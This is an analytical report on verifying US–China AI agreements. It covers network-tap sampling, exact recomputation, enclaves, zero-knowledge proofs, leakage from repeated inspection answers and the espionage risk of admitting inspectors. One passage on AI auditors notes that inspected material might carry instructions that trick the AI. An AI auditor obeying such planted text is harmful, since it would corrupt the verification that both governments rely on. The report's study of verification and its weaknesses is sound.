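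A small share of a large service can still be a lot of activity. A service that produces a million tokens a second, in answers of 400 tokens, gives 216 million answers a day, and 0.1 per cent of that is 216,000. Checking for longer would let the inspecting party detect smaller violations. With 3,000 checks a day for a month, it would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a host that gave only about 7,200 banned answers a day.

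Cankaya argues that the inspecting party doesn't need to catch everything, because a government that has signed an agreement wants to avoid being exposed. If the host would lose 20 times as much from exposure as it would gain by cheating, a detection chance above 5 per cent should deter it. This assumes that the inspecting party would respond firmly and that the host believes it would.

Sampling also depends on recognising a violation. Matching a model against an approved list is simple, but deciding whether an answer helped somebody run a covert influence campaign takes judgement. Cankaya suggests giving that job to AI inspectors, and describes an existing method in which an AI auditor reads private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer conveys at most two bits. However, the material under inspection might contain instructions that trick the AI.

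Work that never crosses the monitored cable is harder to check. The taps suit a service that answers customers, because the questions and answers have to pass through the cable. A training run, however, exchanges most of its data inside the group of servers. To watch training, the inspecting party would need to draw the monitored boundary around a whole cluster or tap the much faster links between machines. Cankaya also suggests comparing how busy the chips were with how much declared work they produced. That might reveal hidden training, but he leaves the details to work that others have not yet published.

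### Can the recomputation match exactly?

Recomputation is most convincing when the same work always gives the same answer, but rounding differences normally prevent this. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports a way to predict the rounding, which depends on the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the host split the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. If the host records these details, a checking computer can reproduce the original result digit for digit, so each check gives a pass or fail. The paper demonstrates this for answers produced on four types of Nvidia chip, including the H100.

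This could also help American and Chinese checking computers get matching results, because according to Cankaya the checker needs only enough information to repeat the calculation in the same order, not the same hardware. His demonstration used a four-billion-parameter model and software he had not tried to make fast. The settings could be useful to a rival, since they show how the host spreads work across its chips, so they would have to stay in the guarded room with the weights.

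A LessWrong commenter on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* objected that exact repetition would be impractical for every kind of work. The commenter argued that a single unpredictable software component would break it, that much of the code belongs to suppliers who don't publish it, and that any update could cause a mismatch without anyone noticing, but accepted that exact repetition of one model's answers had been demonstrated. The objection is strong for training, where the evidence is weakest. It is weaker for a service for customers that runs a few approved models on stable software.

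### Joint data centres, enclaves and proofs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the 2025 study that proposed sampling taps, describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into AI chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. If a host fooled one layer, another might catch it. However, more layers also create more ways for secrets to leak, especially through the interviews. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

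The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes putting simple verification devices in each data centre and having both sides check one special data centre, which would run computations on private data and release only the results. Two governments could examine one building far more thoroughly than hundreds. But the records would presumably have to travel there from the host's other sites, whereas Cankaya's design never lets confidential data leave the building, even in encrypted form. The report says that some large-scale uses of AI could become verifiable "within a few years" with serious effort. It is more pessimistic about verifying small AI devices in weapons, mainly for political reasons.

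In a secure enclave, the chip keeps its work encrypted so that the machine's owner can't read it, and signs a statement of which code it ran. This is the most practical method today, as a test in August 2026 showed. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model on safety questions that nobody had used before. After both parties approved the code, the encrypted questions and weights entered an enclave at Google. Google did not see the questions, AVERI did not see the weights, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

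Both testers were working with the company that owned the enclave, and that company wanted the tests to succeed. A Chinese inspector would have to trust an American chip maker's design and keys, and Cankaya doubts that governments would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign intelligence services, let alone their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that enclaves need more research before governments could use them to confirm what work a chip had done, although the H100 already has the basic feature.

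Enclaves also don't limit what the answer reveals. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), which is about customers who send private information to AI services, warns that outputs can give away more than intended even with controls on them. It proposes letting the customer inspect every disclosure. Cankaya's design gives the host the same protection by sending it a copy of everything that leaves.

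Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a trusted computer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the standard definition, which is that the checker can confirm a claim without learning anything about the hidden data beyond what the claim reveals. The host would run a model and produce a mathematical proof that the recorded answer came from it. The inspectors could check the proof on any computer, and none of their machines would touch the weights.

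The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through 2,048 tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model on one A100 chip. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take about 28 days on one chip, or just under seven hours on 100. If the time kept growing with the square root of the model's size, as it did in those tests, a trillion-parameter model would need about two hours for each pass and much more memory than one chip has. That may be practical for a sample of passes, though nobody seems to have demonstrated it at that size.

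The usual proof systems hide a model's weights but reveal its layout, including the number of layers, which a frontier company might want to keep secret. Researchers have hidden the layout only for an older kind of model used mainly on images. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) makes proofs much faster to produce by not proving the whole computation, but they can reveal some of the model's internal values and possibly its parameters, and hiding these is left to future work. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so reproducing an AI chip's exact rounding inside a proof remains an open problem.

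Some claims may not suit short proofs. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* cites earlier work showing limits on quick verification when a computation relies on answers from an outside source, such as a laboratory test. An AI agreement has a similar problem, because a proof can show that a declared model produced a declared answer but not that the host has no undeclared chips in another building.

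| Approach | What stays secret | What the two sides must trust | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's design | Records and weights stay in the building | Their own computers, the optical parts and the guards | Goal of under 10 per cent of the monitored hardware | Working paper, with some parts tested |
| Six layers | Varies, with interviews the weakest | That a host can't defeat several layers at once | Several systems to build and run | Many parts unbuilt or untested |
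| Joint data centre | Records go only to a building both sides have checked | The joint checks of that building | A new data centre, plus devices elsewhere | Perhaps a few years away with serious effort |
| Secure enclaves | Weights and test questions | The chip maker | Low where the chips already have the feature | Used in 2026 between cooperating parties |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Weights, but usually not the model's layout | The mathematics and the proof software | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on a small model | Laboratory demonstrations |

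For a visit in the next year or two, enclaves are the only method in the table with a completed test on a company's private model, but rivals would find them the hardest to trust.

Chinese researchers have taken an interest in these methods. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that cryptography could prove that events took place without giving away weights or data. In November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of 12 that includes Americans, Chinese and Europeans, described three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Embedded evaluators presumably belong to the first, zero-knowledge proofs to the second, and network taps and joint data centres to the third. The group says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take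 more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. The paper shows that American and Chinese specialists can discuss the same options, but neither government has endorsed any of them.

### How harmless answers add up

All these methods limit what a rival learns beyond the agreed answer, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that the answers themselves can be the problem. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. He assumes that each government wants to avoid being surprised by the other. A government that expected a lasting advantage from a secret lead would have little reason to join.

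Daley worries that a rival can combine reports that look harmless separately. A series of them may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns in chip availability and failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. The rival can compare the reports with power use, satellite images, hiring, publications and equipment shipments. It can also keep them and analyse them years later with better AI, so the host also has to consider what future systems could work out.

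Suppose an agreement bans a certain kind of training, and each week a rival's inspectors ask whether a site has used more than 10,000 chips for any single training run. The host answers yes for nine weeks and no for four, then repeats the pattern. After half a year, the rival has only 26 yes-or-no answers, less than four bytes of data, but can guess that a new run will start the following week and last nine weeks. If the host released a model 12 weeks after each earlier run ended, the rival can also predict the next release to within a week or so.

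Satellite images could also help the rival estimate the size of the run. If the site's estimated power use falls by 28 megawatts whenever the answer changes to no, the run probably uses about 20,000 chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each. Nine weeks on 20,000 chips is about 30 million chip-hours, which gives a good idea of the new model's size. Real schedules would be less regular and power estimates less exact than in this example, but the rival would also have more sources.

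Letting the inspecting party change the question would give away more. If a run could use up to 100,000 chips, the rival could ask whether it used more than 50,000, then more than 75,000 or 25,000 depending on the answer, and so on. Seven answers would narrow the number to a range of about 800 chips.

The host could avoid most of this by agreeing to a question that an honest host always answers the same way, such as whether the sampled records contain a violation. The rival would then learn nothing about the host's schedule from a hundred passes in a row. Cankaya's list of chosen hashes has this property, but if each hash from his taps covered a megabyte of traffic, the rival could count the hashes to find out how busy the service was and when it broke down. Producing hashes at a constant rate would hide this, though the two sides would have to agree exactly where each bundle of traffic ended.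 Cankaya lists the size of the bundles as an open question.

Under the agreement Daley describes, the host couldn't keep the schedule of its large runs secret, because the purpose of the agreement is to have them declared in advance. But it could avoid revealing the site's other activities through the monitoring.

### Fear, doubt and new demands

Daley argues that these inferences could set off a feedback loop. A host that fears them hands over less data, which leaves the inspecting party less certain that the host is complying. Better analysis might recover some of that certainty, but the host would then find it harder to know what else the data reveals. The host then assumes the worst and restricts access further, while the inspecting party asks for more. So a technically better monitoring system could make an agreement less likely.

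Domestic politics can speed up the loop between demands for monitoring and fears of spying. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that how much doubt to accept is a political decision rather than a technical one. During the test ban debates, critics pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but keeping it secret depended on the geology, the digging and what other evidence the test would produce. Opponents of the ban stressed the conditions that would make cheating easiest, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly treat every imaginable way to hide a training run as proof that the agreement was worthless. Meeting their demands would take more intrusive monitoring, which would revive the original fear of spying.

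The test ban talks involved both fear of spies and doubt about compliance, but Daley doesn't show that the whole loop has ever happened, or measure how strong it would be for AI. The loop could also work in reverse. If a host trusted the filters, it could agree to more checks, which would leave opponents with less doubt to exploit. His argument applies best to limits that are hard to verify from outside, such as a limit on training.

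### Daley's test of filterability

Daley proposes judging a monitoring system by its "filterability". The evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, and the host should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. This extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control from a single instrument to a whole agreement. He would ask the body running the system to do four things:

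- state which attackers it expects and what each monitoring method could reveal to them beyond the compliance claim;
- test what leaks when someone asks repeated questions and combines the answers with other data;
- limit how long it keeps information;
- give the host evidence, which the host can check, of how it handled the information.

Cankaya's design handles disclosure well because the host receives a copy of every message that leaves. It partly addresses retention. After a check, the host could fill the inspecting party's computer with random data, then ask for random pieces of it. If the computer returned them correctly and quickly enough, it would have no room left to keep the host's secrets. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. Engineers have done only early experiments, and the drives might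 have hidden spare capacity. The host also couldn't verify that the rival had deleted its copies of the results, so it would have to assume that the rival kept them all.

Nobody has shown that a system can protect secrets when an inspector asks repeated questions and combines the answers with other data. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He says it offers a method but does not show that filtering would work for a whole agreement facing a hostile state. A host could measure each task separately to learn which answers give away the most. In the example above, however, much of the harm came from satellite images and release dates, which no filter in the data centre controls.

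Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and says that filterability would slow the feedback loop but not stop it. He wants to test for doubt as well as leakage. A panel that both governments trusted would try to cheat the system under agreed conditions and publish how uncertain the results were, while keeping its cheating methods secret. An opponent who demanded more access would then have to point to a tested weakness. For the nuclear test ban, an international group of scientists spent two decades on joint technical work before governments adopted many of its ideas. AI companies may replace their models and chips several times before a group working at that pace reports, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, beginning with national or unofficial exercises that need no treaty.

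## Does the spying risk justify keeping inspectors out?

Any inspection will leak some information, so a government that refuses to accept any leakage will never admit inspectors. A better test is whether inspection would make theft much more likely than it already is, and whether verifying the rival's restraint is worth the added risk.

### Counting only the added risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a decision adds to the existing risk. Suppose a host that keeps inspectors out has a 30 per cent chance of losing an important secret to hackers or disloyal employees this year. If admitting inspectors would raise the chance of losing it to 35 per cent, the marginal risk of inspection is 5 percentage points. The host would face the other 30 even if it refused.

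The host also has to count only the benefit that inspectors add to existing monitoring. Suppose losing the secret would do $10 billion of harm, so each added percentage point of risk costs $100 million on average. Suppose also that the rival has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the agreement, that an undetected violation would do $50 billion of harm, and that satellites alone would catch 40 per cent of violations. Each percentage point of detection that inspectors add above that 40 per cent is then worth $50 million. The table compares three kinds of inspection using illustrative figures.

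| Kind of inspection | Added risk of losing the secret | Average cost | Added chance of catching a violation | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escorted visit with the computers logged off | 1 point | $100 million | 5 points | $250 million |
| Visit plus recomputation of sampled work | 5 points | $500 million | 40 points | $2 billion |
| Auditors based in a research laboratory | 30 points | $3 billion | 50 points | $2.5 billion |

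On these figures, the host should accept either kind of visit but not the resident auditors, even though the auditors would catch the most cheating. Secrecy rules can also be too strict. If logging off the computers meant that the visit caught no additional violations, even one point of added risk would be too much.

A host with excellent security might see its risk of losing a secret rise from 2 to 7 per cent if it admits inspectors. The risk would more than triple, but the increase would be only 5 percentage points. If a rival already has a 90 per cent chance of getting the secret, inspection can add at most 10 points.

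These calculations leave out some important effects. Inspections may deter cheating as well as catch it, and if neither side would sign without them, their benefit is the value of the whole agreement. The harm from spying may also be greater, since inspectors might obtain a secret years before hackers would have. An agreement could also raise the baseline risk of theft, because a rival that had stopped training its own models would have more reason to steal one. Nobody can estimate these effects well, but there is some evidence about how much rivals can steal without an inspection.

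### What rivals can take without an inspection

Prosecutors alleged that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. An inspector touring a data centre would be very unlikely to learn as much. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also said an intern used Ding's identity card to make it look as though he was in the office while he was in China promoting his own AI company.

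In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

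The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The case shows that one employee could take a great deal without an inspector's help, but it does not show that a government directed him or that a rival built anything with what he took.

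Intelligence services can also approach senior people directly. In November 2026 press reports alleged that a suspected Chinese operative had targeted Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. China denied the allegations, and Nvidia's board opened an investigation but said it had no reason to believe any secrets had leaked. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang pointed out in CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) that an attempted intelligence operation does not prove that anyone stole technology. Governments should remember this when they judge inspectors too, because an inspector who asks an improper question may have learned nothing from it.

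The public evidence on hacking is weaker. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that David Shedd, a former acting director of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, told a congressional committee in June that China's campaign to steal technology combined hacking with human spies, academic collaboration and investment. He was describing a campaign against Western technology in general. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI heard a more specific account, of an attack on an American AI data centre, but it is second-hand. None of these cases shows a rival government taking a frontier model's weights.

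The largest dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (Anews, *China links US 'smear' of AI theft to 'technological coercion'*, 2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

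In April a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American claims "entirely baseless", according to CNA's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'*. In September China's commerce ministry also called the accusations groundless, but argued that distillation was a neutral and common technique that American companies used on Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). So the two governments disagree about both what happened and whether it counts as theft.

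Distillation needs only access to a service that the company sells to the public, so keeping inspectors out would not stop it. Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities, but not its weights or the methods used to build it.

The secrets are also worth less if rivals can soon catch up by other means. By the earlier estimate, the best open models were three to six months behind the best closed ones. More recently, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, almost matched the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Stealing today's best model might therefore save a rival only months of work, unless an agreement had halted training.

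Even without inspections, the risk that a rival learns about methods and model abilities seems well above zero, while the risk that it gets the weights is much harder to judge. Inspections probably add the most risk for information a rival has few other ways to get, such as the weak points of a particular building.

### Do the United States and China risk the same?

American companies probably have more to lose if their methods and weights are stolen, because a developer that is behind gains more from copying the leader than the leader would gain from copying a rival. China may worry more about what inspectors could learn from its hardware.

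The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, and its prosecutors have opened several large smuggling investigations. In one, they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to send Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. He has pleaded not guilty. According to The Straits Times, a White House official also accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand, but the Chinese government disputes this.

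If some Chinese data centres do contain smuggled chips, an inspector who wrote down their serial numbers would help American prosecutors trace the sellers. Counting chips would do fairly little harm to an American host, but it could be one of the most damaging inspections for a Chinese host. Inspectors could cover each serial number with their own numbered seal and use the seal to recognise the chip on the next visit, but they would still see what type of chip it was. Washington could also promise not to use inspection records to enforce its export rules, though Congress might object to ignoring evidence of smuggling.

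China might also want to hide state projects. Its military programmes are extremely secretive, and at least seven university laboratories that support its armed forces have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips. If military researchers share a data centre with a civilian company, inspectors checking the company could learn about the military work. American companies that work for the Pentagon would have a similar problem.

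Chinese officials do not discuss inspectors in their statements on these disputes, so China's fears about inspection are inferred from its interests. On 9 September Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation, and said she had not read the American reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry said China was willing to talk to the United States on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation", but threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

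The emphasis on equality suggests that Beijing would resist showing more than Washington does, even if Washington thought it had more to hide. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, has favoured cryptographic proofs that protect weights and data, which would suit a host worried about inspectors.

Each side also has something to gain from inspecting the other. Chinese officials have worried that an American model, Anthropic's Mythos, could become a cyber weapon against their country. Identical inspections would therefore bring each side different risks and benefits. The two governments might do better to negotiate separate protections for what each most wants to hide, provided each can still check the same limits.

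### Why technology with both civilian and military uses is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, a fellow arms control scholar, argue that some technologies are much harder to inspect than others because they have both civilian and military uses. They call the ease of telling these uses apart "distinguishability". A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a civilian drone may look the same as a military one. If outsiders can't tell the difference, inspectors have to look more closely.

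Vaynman and Volpe use "integration" for how widely armed forces and the civilian economy rely on a technology. Inspecting a widely used technology can expose many other secrets. Agreements are hardest when a technology is widely integrated and its military uses are difficult to distinguish from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where the trade-off between transparency and security is harshest.

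One study examined 24 technologies that states have used to make weapons. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and usually sits apart from the rest of the economy, so states could accept intrusive inspections. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections could assure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give it less reason to attack. The host can therefore benefit from proving its own compliance, as well as from inspecting its rival.

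In the 1960s American intelligence could distinguish scientific satellites from weapons fairly easily, but by the 1970s a spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Military and commercial users had also come to rely on satellites much more. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said that the information disclosed through inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

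Vaynman and Volpe place five technologies in the dead zone, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. The only arms control agreement covering any of them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because a military AI system may look just like a civilian one until someone examines its code. As an alternative, they suggest agreements on how states use a technology, although nobody could respond to a violation until after the damage was done.

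Five technologies is a small sample, and other disputes could have caused some of the talks to fail. Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics matters and claim only that technology has an effect of its own. Their argument is also mainly about military AI. Under an agreement that capped the size of training runs, inspectors would need to know how many chips had worked together and for how long, not whether a model was military. The largest runs, somewhat like enrichment plants, might be easier to find than a military model. But the same buildings may serve thousands of customers, so the risk of exposing other secrets remains high. A working information barrier would reduce that risk, but rivals have never used one on AI.

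### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The United States rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention partly because of the risk to its secrets. The 1972 treaty bans germ weapons but contains no means of checking compliance. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text, even with changes.

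In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley first argued that the protocol would detect very little. The United States alone had thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and their number and locations kept changing. His government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not provide useful, accurate or complete information.

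He then argued that the visits could still do harm. The United States had the largest declared programme for defence against germ weapons, so it had the most military information to protect. In the drug industry, a plant's capacity alone could reveal a company's likely market and profits, and its equipment layout could show how it produced more cheaply. Companies would have to use the protocol's safeguards so often that rivals could present the secrecy as evidence of guilt. Mahley concluded that, however the protocol was balanced, its "utility" could not outweigh its risk. Given his view of the benefits, even a small added risk was enough to justify refusal.

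The critics disputed both sides of this calculation. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, listed 11 reports of practice visits to vaccine plants, pharmaceutical companies and biodefence sites in countries including Britain, Germany and Iran, and said the visits had shown minimal risk to commercial or military secrets. They also quoted Mahley's own testimony from September 2000 that inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention had so far not compromised sensitive American information. He was confident then that the United States could achieve equal protection for biology.

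Pearson and colleagues also complained that the United States had failed to compare the protocol with having no protocol. The existing convention had patchy voluntary declarations and no procedure for visiting a suspicious site, so even a weak system might have been an improvement. This comparison does not prove that the benefits would have been large, but they could have been more than negligible even if, as Mahley said, the protocol would have missed many violations.

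The practice visits are useful evidence about accidental leaks but weaker evidence about spying, because the hosts ran them with cooperative visitors. Chemical inspections are better evidence because they involved real inspectors. Still, in 2000 those inspections had been running for only about three years, and a government may not know when a skilled spy has succeeded.

Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther took a middle position in *A Tough Call*. They thought the protocol would improve compliance among states that already meant to comply. This would have been of limited help against a state determined to cheat, which was Washington's main concern. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the protocol, as Whitehair and Brugger describe in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Supporters could not easily have gone ahead without the United States,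 because it had the largest biodefence programme.

An AI agreement could be as hard to inspect as a biological one or much easier, depending on what it limits. If inspectors could visit 100 of 10,000 biological facilities in a year, they would have a 1 per cent chance of reaching a single illegal laboratory. If an agreement covered 50 very large data centres, 100 visits would be enough to inspect each one twice. Limits on AI research look more like the biological case, because useful experiments can run on a handful of chips almost anywhere.

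### The case for refusing

The best argument for refusal is that some losses are permanent. If a rival's inspectors learn a training method, the host can't undo that by leaving the agreement. A government that refuses this year can still admit inspectors later, when it has better security and better-tested equipment. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. A cautious host could insist on finishing that work before it admits inspectors.

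Refusal also makes sense if any inspection safe enough to accept would find almost nothing. A rival could cheat while pointing to its clean inspection record, and the host would have accepted some added risk in return for false reassurance. The use of UNSCOM for spying gives hosts a reason to doubt promises that an international body will keep its inspectors honest.

But if the host delays inspections while AI improves quickly, a rival may finish a dangerous training run before the host feels ready, and secrets can leak during the delay anyway. Refusal is therefore easiest to defend for resident auditors and open-ended questions about research, and harder to defend for chip counts, unless the host is hiding how it got the chips.

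### The case for admitting inspectors with limits

Supporters of limited access can accept that inspectors will spy. They need only show that the benefits of a particular inspection outweigh the risk it adds. The host can run mock inspections with trusted outsiders, then admit the rival to a building that contains few secrets, and open more sensitive sites only if the first visits go well. It can stop at any stage if it finds a leak.

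Governments could begin much of this work without a treaty. IFP recommends that an American consortium build a fully verifiable data centre, create test sites for inspection hardware and fund prizes for improving it. It wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify future commitments. IFP also recommends tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, so supporting verification does not require trusting China or giving up the American lead.

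The safe early stages of inspection, such as counting chips, may show very little. Once inspectors were inside, doubts about compliance could also lead to demands for more access, as in Daley's feedback loop. An agreement should therefore set out in advance what would justify each further step, or the host will have to decide under pressure during a dispute.

### The case for watching from outside

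A government can avoid the risk of admitting foreign inspectors by agreeing only to limits that the other side can check with its own satellites and intelligence. This has worked before. Vaynman and Volpe identify eight technologies that states limited without any cooperative monitoring, including warships under the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. Spies could watch shipyards, and battleships' heavy guns and armour were hard to disguise.

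IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign AI computing on their own. This would help even if governments never reached an agreement. If they did reach one, better outside monitoring would leave less for inspectors to check, so they would need less access.

Outside monitoring would suit a limit on the number or size of large data centres, but it would be much worse at detecting a forbidden training run inside a permitted one. Remote instruments inside the building could detect more, though they would need the host's consent and bring back the risks of foreign equipment. A government that relies entirely on outside monitoring therefore has to accept either simpler limits or more undetected cheating.

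A government would need someone able to weigh the risks of admitting inspectors against the benefits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap in both countries between the people who understand frontier models and the officials with power to act. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has much of the government's expertise in testing models but no regulatory authority. Security agencies know more about foreign spies but less about what a particular training method is worth. An agency that would be blamed for a leak but get no credit for catching a violation would also tend to recommend keeping inspectors out.

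Companies have a similar bias, because they would bear much of the loss from a stolen method while the whole country would benefit from a rival's restraint. A government that wanted them to admit inspectors might have to pay for the extra security and compensate them for losses, though it would be hard to prove that an inspector had caused one.
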